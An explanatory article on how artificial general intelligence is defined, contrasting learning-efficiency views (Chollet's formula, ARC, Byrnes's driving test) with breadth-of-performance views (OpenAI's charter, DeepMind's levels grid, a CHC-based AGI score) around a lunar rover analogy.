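# Defining artificial general intelligence by transfer to new domains

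## What AGI definitions try to pick out

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system whose ability is general rather than narrow. A common way to explain "general" is by comparison with a person who learned to drive a car on ordinary roads and, after a little extra training, can operate a lunar rover on unfamiliar ground.

People use this lunar rover analogy to make a point about machines. A program built to steer a car on a highway would probably be useless in the rover until engineers had rebuilt or retrained it. A machine with general intelligence would do what the driver does: take what it had learned on the road, keep the parts that still apply and adjust the rest. On this picture the test of generality is how a system fares in a place nobody prepared it for. (Apollo astronauts did drive a rover on the Moon, so the human half of the comparison is open to checking.)

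The story is about a physical task, but much current usage of "AGI" leaves physical tasks out. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection, so a system could meet such a definition without ever driving anything.

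### Where the term came from

The earliest reported use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. The paper argues that self-replicating factories and advanced machine intelligence would destabilize any confrontation between roughly equal powers. Its definition covers AI systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can stand in for a human mind in almost any phase of industrial or military work. Such systems need not resemble a brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether the same kind of system could replace people in running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

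Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term, learned of Gubrud's paper only after he had adopted the phrase. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI with broad, human-level abilities, with the working title "Real AI". He thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel felt that it lacked a certain pizazz but took it.

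Goertzel could have used "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term for much the same idea, instead of "artificial general intelligence". But the opposite of strong is weak, and Goertzel thought it needlessly rude to call a championship-level chess machine weak. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for John Searle's thesis about whether a computer that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" had the advantage of echoing the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer from the way scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Goertzel acknowledged that the word was imperfect too, because every real system will solve some kinds of problem better than others, so none will ever be totally general.

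The term "AGI" was coined to contrast with narrow AI, meaning a system competent only at the task or family of tasks that its makers built or trained it for. The standard example was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the same year as Gubrud's paper. According to Mitchell, "AGI" became popular among computer scientists who thought projects like Deep Blue had drawn the field away from its original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, told Scientific American that the term was pejorative because it divided her colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on games, although some of the work on games later helped advance machine intelligence.

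*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) gives a practical mark of narrowness. If the context or specification of a task changes even a little, a human usually has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did. A human driver may need teaching but already has the ability to learn, so nobody has to reconfigure them.

Most writers treat the step from narrow to general as a matter of degree. In *51. AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (Byford and Miles, 2021), the science communicator Robert Miles illustrates this with three programs. Stockfish plays only chess. AlphaZero is one algorithm that can learn chess, Go or shogi, and its successor MuZero can also learn Atari video games. AlphaZero's learning procedure was fairly general, but each trained player was as narrow as Stockfish. Its developers trained a separate copy for each board game, starting from random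 play, so nothing learned at chess carried over to Go.

The range of a system's abilities is also distinct from their level, a distinction Goertzel says he has formalized. Deep Blue had a very high level of ability, but only in chess. According to AISafety.info, some people call DeepMind's Gato an AGI because a single model performs many tasks, while the more common usage also requires at least human-level competence. That usage brings AGI close to "human-level AI", and *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) documents that writers often treat the two terms as synonyms, which the paper considers a mistake. Much of the trouble with definitions arises because many of them switch between requiring a human range of abilities ("as general as a person") and a human level of ability ("as good as a person").

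### The vocabulary of learning and transfer

Arguments about the rover rely on a few terms from psychology and machine learning. A *domain* is a family of tasks that share rules, inputs and actions, such as driving on roads or playing chess. The boundaries are loose. For someone who learned in a small car on the right side of the road, driving a rented van on the left could be a new domain or an unfamiliar case of the old one. The rover can likewise be described as more driving or as something new, depending on how broadly domains are defined.

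*Skill* is what a person or system can do now. The ability to acquire skill is how readily they learn to do something else. Two pianists might play the same sonata equally well, one after ten years of lessons and the other after two, and a listener could not tell from a recording which of them had learned faster.

*Transfer* is the effect of learning in one domain on learning or performance in another. Knowing Spanish helps a great deal in learning Italian, which is *positive* transfer. But a Spanish speaker may take the Italian word *burro*, which means butter, to mean donkey, as it does in Spanish. This interference is *negative* transfer. Spanish to Italian is also *near* transfer, since the two domains are much alike. Parents who send a child to chess lessons to improve the child's marks in mathematics are hoping for *far* transfer, between domains that share little on the surface. The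 rover is harder to classify as near or far, because it has wheels and a seat and goes where the driver steers, but lunar gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's and there is no road.

One simple way to put a number on transfer is to count the practice that earlier experience saves. Let *n*₀ be the hours a complete novice needs to reach some standard in the new domain, and *n*₁ the hours needed by someone who has already learned the old one. The saving is then

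(*n*₀ − *n*₁) / *n*₀.

Suppose a novice needs 40 hours to learn to drive a delivery van and a car driver needs 10. The car driver has saved 30 hours out of 40, or 75%. The saving is zero if the earlier experience makes no difference, and negative if it slows learning. In the rover story, "a little extra training" means that *n*₁ is small, but we aren't given *n*₀, the time that somebody who had never driven anything would take. If a rover is easy for anyone to operate, a driver's quick success is weak evidence of transfer from the car.

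*Priors* are what a learner has built in before any experience. Animals get them from evolution, and machines get them from their designers. For example, a foal can usually stand within hours of birth without being taught, and a chess program doesn't have to discover the rules of chess if a programmer has written them in. A human driver's priors presumably include much of what they need to see and balance, although humans did not evolve to drive.

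Much of what designers do not build into an AI model comes from *pretraining*, the first, broad training on large amounts of data, before anyone adapts the model to a task. *Fine-tuning* is further training of that model on a smaller amount of data from the new task.

*Zero-shot* performance is performance in a new domain without any training in it. Driving a rental car of an unfamiliar make straight out of the lot comes close. The rover driver's performance isn't zero-shot, because they get some training first. The relevant quantity for them is *sample efficiency*, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A toddler who has seen one giraffe in a picture book will often recognize the next one at the zoo, which shows high sample efficiency if we don't count everything else the toddler had already seen.

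### Two claims in one analogy

In these terms, the rover analogy contains two claims. One is that a person can do many things, including operating a rover. The other is that a person can learn new things with little effort. It is easy to mistake these for a single claim because they usually go together in humans. People who can do many things have mostly learned to do them.

A machine can have a wide range of skills without being able to transfer what it learns between domains. MIRI's *What is AGI?* describes an imaginary "Kludge AI", which researchers build by combining many of the best narrow programs. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most, as some people are. But it would not necessarily be able to transfer what it learned in one domain to another, or to solve a fairly arbitrary problem in a fairly arbitrary setting, so MIRI does not consider it generally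 intelligent. The researchers could keep adding programs, including one for driving a rover, until the system could do as many tasks as any human. It would then pass a test of driving a rover without having learned anything from driving a car. Only a task the researchers had not foreseen would distinguish it from a system that can transfer what it learns.

The history of AI has milder versions of this. MIRI recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues expected a successful chess machine to reach the core of human intellectual endeavor, but the machines that came to beat every human at chess could do little else. Google's early driverless car is closer to the rover example. It depended on precise maps, made beforehand, of almost every road and parking lot it might need, so its ability to drive there was weak evidence that it could drive on the Moon. Observers can usually infer from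 a person's skill that the person is able to learn, but they cannot safely infer this about a machine.

A system can also have few abilities but learn quickly. Young children can do very few of the things that adults do, yet the psychologist Alison Gopnik describes them in Scientific American as flexible, fast learners who are poor at long-term planning. A machine like that would do badly in any survey of its present abilities, but given time to learn, it might be the better candidate for the rover.

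Existing definitions combine the two claims in different proportions, often without comment. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* puts the ability to learn and the ability to apply knowledge across many tasks into one sentence. The survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) requires success at complex tasks across multiple domains with no additional training. Read strictly, that is a zero-shot standard, which the rover driver would fail, but the same survey also describes AGI as limited in scope, adaptive and extensible, which fits the driver very well. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* has a similar tension, because it includes in generality both acquiring new skills efficiently and carrying knowledge into new settings without retraining for the task, and efficient learning is a different standard from no learning. *What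 the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) clearly favors learning. It measures intelligence by how fast a system can adapt and how much energy it needs to do so, and its benchmark for AGI is the adaptability of a human scientist.

Proposed tests divide in the same way. MIRI collects several, including Goertzel's suggestion that a robot should enroll at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree, which is largely a test of learning. Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founders, proposed that machines should be able to do the jobs people are paid for. That is a test of range, and a system could pass it regardless of how it acquired its abilities. Goertzel and colleagues also proposed the "coffee test", which closely resembles the rover story but is set in a kitchen instead of on the Moon. A robot has to walk into an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee.

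Some computer scientists say that AGI already exists while others think the term is empty, partly because they stress different claims. Those who stress how easily people learn define general intelligence as the ability to learn new domains, and treat what a system can already do as at most indirect evidence of it. Those who stress how many things a person can do define it as breadth of human-level performance, however the system achieved it. Others stress neither, because they think all intelligence, including human intelligence, is specialized. In their view, a driver who copes on the Moon has only met a problem that happens to suit human abilities.

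## The view that general intelligence is the ability to learn new domains

People drive cars and do algebra, although neither existed in the environment where the human brain evolved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, bases a definition of AGI on that observation in the Arbital entry *Artificial General Intelligence*. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but people have to learn to drive and do algebra, because evolution has had no time to make either instinctive. Yudkowsky infers that the brain's methods of learning work across domains, well enough for people to learn a great many new ones within a lifetime. An AGI would be a machine that could also learn a wide variety of domains, including some it had no information about when it was first switched on.

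The argument rests on a comparison with other animals. Chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA with humans and have brains about a third the size, yet humans are far better at shipbuilding, metalwork and algebra. Evolution is unlikely to have improved the human brain separately for each of these skills. A simpler explanation is that the skills share parts, such as planning in stages or correcting a movement while making it, and that human brains are better at those parts. The shared parts may be easy to miss because ships and anvils look so different.

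This is good evidence that some shared ability exists, but we can't infer from it how far that ability extends beyond any given skill. Someone who can drive a blue car needs no practice to drive a red one. On the other hand, some people seriously predicted that superhuman play at Go would require general AI, and it didn't. Transfer from driving a car to driving a lunar rover lies somewhere between these cases, and we have to find out where by studying cars, rovers and drivers.

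Yudkowsky doesn't think people are perfectly general, because they find walking easier to learn than calculus, although calculus is objectively much easier. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an essay from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends judging how general something is by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. The essay compares two newcomers to a town. One memorizes the turns to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while the other studies a map. The first may be quicker on those three trips, but the second can drive anywhere in town, avoid rush-hour traffic and perhaps even plan the streets of another town.

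The essay concedes that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of generality. Defining a more general system as one that copes with a wider range of environments requires a way to count environments and grade their difficulty. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, made the best-known attempt at a measure of generality in *On the Measure of Intelligence*.

### Why skill alone proves nothing

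Chollet (2019) begins by criticizing how AI researchers evaluate their systems, which is to compare a machine's skill with a person's at a chosen task, such as a board game or a video game. Skill depends heavily on a system's priors and experience, so developers can "buy" it, as Chollet puts it, by supplying as much of either as they like.

Developers can give a program skill through priors, by writing an expert's knowledge into it, or through data. A driving program could, for example, store a billion recorded traffic situations, each with the right response. In a new situation, it would find the closest recording and copy the response. With enough recordings, it would drive well on any road resembling those recorded, and its score on a road test might match a good driver's. But it would not have worked out anything about driving, and the closest recording would be of little use on the Moon.

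On Chollet's view, no task, however impressive, can prove that a system is intelligent, because developers can prepare for any task fixed in advance. He instead judges intelligence by how much skill a system gains from limited priors and experience. ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests Chollet devised, summarizes the definition in its *ARC-AGI Series* as "how quickly can you learn new skills?"

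### The formula term by term

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks. For a single task the formula has roughly this shape:

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The intelligence of the system is the average of this quantity over all the tasks in the scope.

*Scope* is the set of tasks that the evaluator chooses to average over. On this definition, a system has intelligence only relative to a scope. Chollet is interested in the scope of tasks that people can learn. The evaluator also weights each task so that performing well at one counts about as much as performing well at another.

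*Skill* is the threshold of performance that the evaluator requires. A system that never reaches it gets no credit for that task.

The other terms are shares of information, which Chollet measures using algorithmic information theory. The *algorithmic complexity* of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because the program would have to contain nearly the whole list. Let *S* be the shortest program that performs the task up to the threshold, and *H*(*S*) its complexity. *H*(*S* | *X*) is then the amount of information that someone who already has *X* still needs to produce *S*. Real solutions would be enormous, but suppose that *S* contains 100 bits.

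*Priors* are the share of the solution that the learner has before training begins. With *L*₀ for the learner at the start,

priors = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *L*₀)] / *H*(*S*).

If the designers have built in 20 of the 100 bits, the value for the system's priors is 0.2. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a library of chess openings would not add to the priors of a system that is learning to drive.

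*Experience* is the relevant information in the training data that the learner doesn't already have, added up over the steps of training. If *L*ₜ is the learner at step *t* and *d*ₜ is the data it receives at that step,

experience = Σₜ [*H*(*S* | *L*ₜ) − *H*(*S* | *L*ₜ, *d*ₜ)] / *H*(*S*).

This means that a slow learner can use up more experience than a fast learner from identical lessons. Suppose two learners both start with 20 bits and go through the same lesson three times, and the lesson contains 40 more bits. The fast learner absorbs all 40 the first time, so the repeats contain nothing new for it and its experience is 0.4. The slow learner absorbs 20 bits the first time, 10 the second and 10 the third. The lesson therefore contained 40 new bits for it the first time, 20 the second and 10 the third, which makes 70 bits, or an experience of 0.7.

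*Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that the learner has to work out for itself. If *F* is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples,

generalization difficulty = *H*(*S* | *F*, *L*₀) / *H*(*S*).

Chollet's one-sentence summary describes this term as the share that the training solution explains, which is the opposite of what the formula gives. The formula is the version that fits the rest of the paper. When the simplest solution to the training examples also passes the test, the difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the system's intelligence however well the system performs. In the example, the two learners had 20 bits at the start and the lessons supplied 40, which leaves 40 for them to work out, so the difficulty is 0.4.

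If both learners reach the threshold, and we set skill and the task's weight to 1, the fast learner scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. The slow learner scores 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.44.

A learner could reach the threshold after many different courses of training, which Chollet calls curricula. His full formula sums over all the successful curricula and weights each by its probability, so a learner that succeeds only with ideal training will tend to score below one that succeeds with almost any training.

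Efficiency here means learning from little information. The formula leaves out computing time, energy and the risks a learner runs while practicing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that attempt Chollet's tests, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000, and cites this as support for Chollet's idea. But the survey measures efficiency by comparing performance with cost. A system might be cheap to run because its developers had already spent heavily on training it. It would then look efficient on the survey's measure but much less so on Chollet's.

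### A small worked ratio

Hardly anyone who tests a real system knows these quantities. A cruder ratio keeps the main idea:

score / number of practice tasks.

Suppose systems A and B both score 80 out of 100 on a new task, A after 3 practice tasks and B after 1,000. A scored about 26.7 points per practice task (80 / 3), and B scored 0.08 (80 / 1,000). A learned about 333 times as efficiently as B, but their final scores alone don't show this difference.

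The biggest omission is priors. Suppose that A's developers had built in knowledge worth 1,997 practice tasks, while B started with nothing relevant. If we add priors to the denominator, A's ratio falls to 80 / 2,000, or 0.04, while B's stays at 0.08, so B is now twice as efficient as A. People disagree about how much of a pretrained model's knowledge belongs in the denominator, and for present AI systems the answer can decide the ranking.

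The ratio also gives every practice task equal weight, but A's three practice tasks may have been near copies of the final task, leaving little to generalize. A single task also can't represent a whole scope, since A might do badly on every other task in it.

The ranking may also depend on the choice of 80 as the score for comparison. Suppose A never gets beyond 80 however long it practices, while B reaches 95 after 1,500 tasks. An evaluator who sets the threshold at 80 will prefer A, but one who sets it at 95 will give A no credit. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues, in a related objection to defining intelligence as learning efficiency, that the rate at which a learner gains skill varies substantially with the stage of learning and the subject. Chollet's formula still gives an answer once someone has chosen a threshold and a scope, but it doesn't specify which threshold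 to choose.

### Where the rover falls among levels of generalization

Chollet also sorts systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. The lowest level is no generalization, as in a tic-tac-toe program that has worked through every possible position, so none is new to it.

*Local generalization* means handling new cases of a familiar kind, given plenty of examples. An image classifier that has seen thousands of cats and dogs can usually label a new photograph of a cat. *Broad generalization* means handling a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including in situations the designers did not foresee. Chollet's examples include driving in the real world and the coffee test. In 2019, he thought even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached this level.

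*Extreme generalization* is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. The only examples Chollet could give were humans and possibly some other animals. He uses "generality" only for extreme generalization over the range of tasks within human experience.

These levels have no sharp borders, but researchers can make them more concrete in small artificial worlds. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) uses a family of tasks that combine simple rules, and sets the difficulty by which rules, and how many, are missing from training. The paper classes the lower three of its four test levels as local generalization in Chollet's sense, and the hardest as only a small step toward broad generalization.

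Driving a lunar rover seems to belong under broad generalization. The vehicle and setting are unusual, but the operator still has to steer around obstacles, judge slopes and avoid tipping over. A system that went from cars to rovers would have shown flexibility within driving, but not the generality that Chollet has in mind or that Yudkowsky illustrates with examples such as algebra, which shares almost nothing with the activities of a prehistoric forager. The rover example therefore requires less generality than the definitions it is usually used to illustrate. A better analogy for extreme generalization would be a car driver learning contract law.

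One could argue for a higher placement if enough of a driver's habits turned out to fail on the Moon. The placement also depends on Chollet's distinction between situations that are new only to the system and those that are new to its developers as well. If a company knew the rover test was coming, its engineers could build a simulator with craters and one-sixth gravity. The finished system might then handle the real Moon on its first visit, but the engineers would have done much of the generalizing.

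### A learner that nobody has to redesign

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, means a learner of this kind by "AGI", and has described the driving case in a form that an engineer could try in principle. Take a general-purpose learning algorithm. Let it spend the equivalent of 18 years wandering around virtual worlds such as Minecraft, watching videos and reading books. Then give it 30 hours of practice in real cars, with minimal instruction. A human brain can become a competent driver on roughly that schedule. (Whether the 18 years should count as practice is part of the dispute about priors and pretraining.)

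Byrnes argues that no existing algorithm can do this, because if one could, somebody would have used it. It would have been far easier than what the driverless car companies Waymo and Tesla have been doing. This is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, because people might know how to build such a model and not have done so if it were too big for a car's computer or too expensive to run. Byrnes doubts that these practical obstacles are the explanation.

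*what do i mean by artificial general intelligence* draws the same contrast for the whole economy. AI as most people think of it today needs further research and development for each improvement at a task. With AGI, engineers would need only one design. Many copies of it could learn every job on their own, much as copies of one human brain design, barely changed since humans lived on the savannah, built the global economy from scratch. In *"Artificial General Intelligence": an extremely brief FAQ* (2024), Byrnes wrote that ChatGPT was not an AGI in this sense and that he thought no such system existed yet.

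The versions of this view classify slow learners differently. Suppose a machine could eventually learn anything a person can, but needed a thousand times as much practice. Yudkowsky's definition has no explicit limit on practice, so the machine would probably qualify. It would score poorly on Chollet's formula and fail Byrnes's driving test by a wide margin, needing 30,000 hours of practice instead of 30. Yet if a thousand copies could practice at once and pool what they learned, an employer might not notice the difference, and no engineer would have to redesign anything, so the machine could fit the economic description while failing the driving test. Michael Timothy Bennett, whose definition in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* is also based on adaptation, would presumably rate the machine lower because of the energy all those copies used.

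### Whether learning efficiency is the whole of intelligence

One objection to Chollet's definition is that it treats something intelligent beings do as intelligence itself. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, raises this objection mildly. One speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, whereas acquiring a skill is a process. The other doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. The everyday notion and the definition seem to disagree about an elderly mathematician who learns new subjects slowly but still sees at once where a student's proof goes wrong. Chollet could answer that the mathematician is using skill acquired earlier, but most people would still call it intelligence.

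*On the universal definition of intelligence* also raises the practical concern that researchers who adopted the definition would work only on making systems learn efficiently and neglect their performance on particular tasks that matter. A hospital that wants a program to read X-rays has little reason to care whether the program learned from a thousand images or a million. This seems a fair warning against making the definition the sole goal of research, but it is a weaker objection to the definition itself, because a measure of learning can be accurate even if the hospital has no use for it.

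Chollet's definition also doesn't address whether a system sets its own goals, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes in its audit of several families of AGI definitions. The paper doesn't settle whether doing tasks on request is enough. A system could score very well on Chollet's measure without ever practicing anything unless told to, whereas Byrnes's workers learn their jobs autonomously.

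### Whether anyone can measure it

Even people who accept that intelligence is learning efficiency cannot compute Chollet's formula exactly, because three of its terms depend on the length of the shortest program for a task. Any working program sets an upper limit on that length, but showing that no shorter program works requires knowing which shorter candidates ever finish running. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine this. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's earlier measure of machine intelligence also relies on algorithmic complexity, and *Universal Intelligence* (2007) names the same problem as the measure's main drawback.

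Chollet accepts this and treats the formula as a guide to designing tests. An evaluator can replace algorithmic complexity with a computable approximation. Holding some terms fixed also helps. If two systems have to reach the same threshold on the same tasks, the evaluator can compare how much experience each one needed. Priors are the most awkward term, because quantifying everything that a brain or a program contains at the start is impractical. Chollet's solution is to state which priors a test assumes and to choose ones that all the test-takers can be expected to share.

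He built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) along these lines. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The assumed priors are meant to be close to those humans are born with, such as a grasp of objects, small numbers and simple shapes. Vocabulary and general knowledge help little. Giving only a few examples per puzzle limits task-specific experience, and using puzzles that neither the solver nor its developers have seen makes it harder to prepare the solver for them in advance.

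This answers the objection for many purposes, because ARC can support a rough comparison between learners who face the same puzzles, but ARC does not give the quantity in the formula. Chollet lists several weaknesses, including that he had not measured how much generalization the puzzles require or shown that ARC scores predict ability at anything else. AI systems' scores on ARC and its successors are therefore evidence about learning in one kind of setting. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the approach may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. It also points out that the second version of the test changed the difficulty, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

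*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, by contrast, uses artificial worlds. Because the researchers wrote all the rules, they know exactly which ones a system has never seen and can measure generalization. But these worlds are tiny, and nobody could make a comparable list of the rules of driving, let alone of driving on the Moon. The more precisely we can measure generalization difficulty, the further we seem to get from the cases that made people want a definition of AGI.

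Scope can't be approximated, because it has no correct value. Somebody has to choose which tasks to average over and how much weight to give each one. Chollet chooses the range of human experience, partly because he thinks it unreasonable to aim for a system that could learn every task possible in our universe. That is a sensible choice for anyone who wants machines to do what people do, but evaluators can still disagree about what it covers. One might include everything people learn to do with their hands and feet, and so have a reason to test systems on a rover, while another might include only what people learn to do at a computer. The two could rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders without either of them making a mistake.

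## The view that general intelligence is breadth of human-level performance

People who define AGI by breadth ask whether a system performs about as well as humans across a wide range of tasks, regardless of how it came to do so.

This view is most persuasive when someone has to act on whether a system counts as AGI. A program that can talk employees into revealing their passwords is equally dangerous whether it learned from ten conversations or ten billion. Translators who wonder if a machine will take their work have little use for knowing how efficiently it learned. A law about AGI needs a threshold that inspectors can check, and they can check performance by giving a system and a group of people the same tasks and comparing the results. To measure how efficiently the system learned, they would also need to know what its developers built in and what data they used, which companies often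 keep secret. When Google DeepMind published a scale based on performance, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in the newsletter Import AI (2023) that policymakers could simply refer to it, because its baseline is rough human performance, which can be measured.

These are good reasons to measure what systems can do, but not all of them are reasons to care about breadth. A government worried about pandemics needs to know whether a system can engineer a pathogen, and a system might be able to do that but fail at most office jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines "pandemic AI" and "cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI and notes that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. Breadth matters more for questions about many activities at once, such as how much of an economy one system could run.

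### From making coffee to passing a driving exam

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI, ranked four practical tests of AGI by apparent difficulty. The first was a version of the Turing test in which a program had to convince half the judges that it was human in a 30-minute conversation that included sound and images. The second was the coffee test, based on Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's prediction that nobody would ever build a robot able to make coffee in an unfamiliar house. The third was the robot college student test, and the fourth was Nilsson's employment test.

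Muehlhauser leaned toward the employment test and described how to carry it out. Examiners would agree on a list of economically important jobs and set a vocational exam for each. A machine applying to be a truck driver, for example, would take the written and driving exams for a U.S. commercial license. Nilsson required only that machines be able to automate the jobs, not that anyone use them to do so, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip manufacturing did.

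Muehlhauser admitted that the test is a little unfair, since probably no human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. He answered that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI, with a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep, could presumably train itself much faster. This explains why a machine that learns well would pass, but the exams can't distinguish such a machine from Muehlhauser's Kludge AI, an imaginary bundle of narrow programs that could get the same marks if it contained one for each exam.

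Passing a short list of tasks may also not be enough to show that a system is an AGI. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023) discuss five tasks proposed by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of which is to work as a competent cook in any kitchen. They write that failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing all five would show that it is one.

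### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter avoids lists and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". People already measure the economic value of work, but the definition doesn't specify which measure to use. Suppose office work takes up 40% of an economy's working hours and earns 60% of its wages. A system that outperformed people at all office work, and at nothing else, would meet the definition if we counted wages but not hours. Driving a lunar rover would count for almost nothing by either measure, because hardly anybody is paid to do it. The definition also doesn't specify whether the system has to outperform typical workers or the best ones.

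Morris and colleagues object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. They add that a definition based on economic value seems to require deployment, although legal or social obstacles might keep a very capable system out of use. The second objection seems less fair to the charter, which requires a system to outperform people, not to replace them. It applies better to a definition based on profit, such as the one OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, which would treat AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent.

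Much valuable work is physical, so the charter could be read as requiring robots. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since a company can think robots are necessary for AGI and still find them too expensive to work on. OpenAI has since published new principles. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* reports that they focus less on long-term risks than the charter did and more on how AI is already changing society. The charter still contains the definition. OpenAI's president reportedly greeted a new model in September 2026 with "Welcome to the AGI era", but the blog Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials did not show how the model met that definition.

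### A grid of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, compared nine definitions of AGI, including the charter's, before proposing a scale of their own. One of their principles is to look at capabilities and ignore the processes behind them, so an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do. Another is to keep performance apart from generality. They put performance in the rows of a grid and generality in the columns:

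| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly's grammar checker | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
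| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Level 0 is for things that are not AI, such as a calculator. From level 2 upward, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with literate adults. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best fits most earlier definitions, while OpenAI's charter is closer to "Virtuoso AGI".

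The same model can belong at more than one level of the grid. In 2023 the best language models were competent at some narrow tasks, such as writing short essays, but only at the "Emerging" level as general systems. This may be why *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the framework put current systems at competent narrow AI and not at any level of AGI, although ChatGPT appears in the grid under "Emerging AGI". These placements are all approximate, because nobody had a standard set of tasks for assigning them.

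The grid has five levels of performance above zero but only two degrees of generality, so it can't show that one general system handles a wider range of tasks than another at the same performance level. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also sets out levels of generality for AI agents. It makes a point relevant to the policy argument, that generality alone isn't enough to transform a society. The technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions.

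The heading of the general column is the most important cell for the dispute about the rover. It requires a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive abilities like learning new skills". Physical skills would make a system more general, but Morris and colleagues do not require them. A system must be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask a human for help. Morris and colleagues took this partly from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who described AGI as AI that can *learn* to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human.

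A definition can ignore processes and still require learning, because an outsider can observe learning. An examiner can invent a board game, let a system play it and count the games it needs to become competent, without knowing anything about how the system works. The grid leaves open how much learning should count compared with everything else in the column.

### Scoring a machine as a well-educated adult

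Hendrycks and colleagues give a definite answer to that question by attaching a number to every ability. They define AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they borrow from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built by giving many people many tests and analyzing which scores rise and fall together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits, below those. Most major intelligence tests have followed it, openly or not, for more than two decades.

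From the theory they take ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of an overall "AGI score". A system that scores 100% is an AGI. The examples in this table are typical of what a tester would ask for:

| Ability (maximum 10%) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
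| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flight times and a meeting | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Repeat a short list of words in order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number from days ago | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
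| Auditory processing | Decide whether two invented words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

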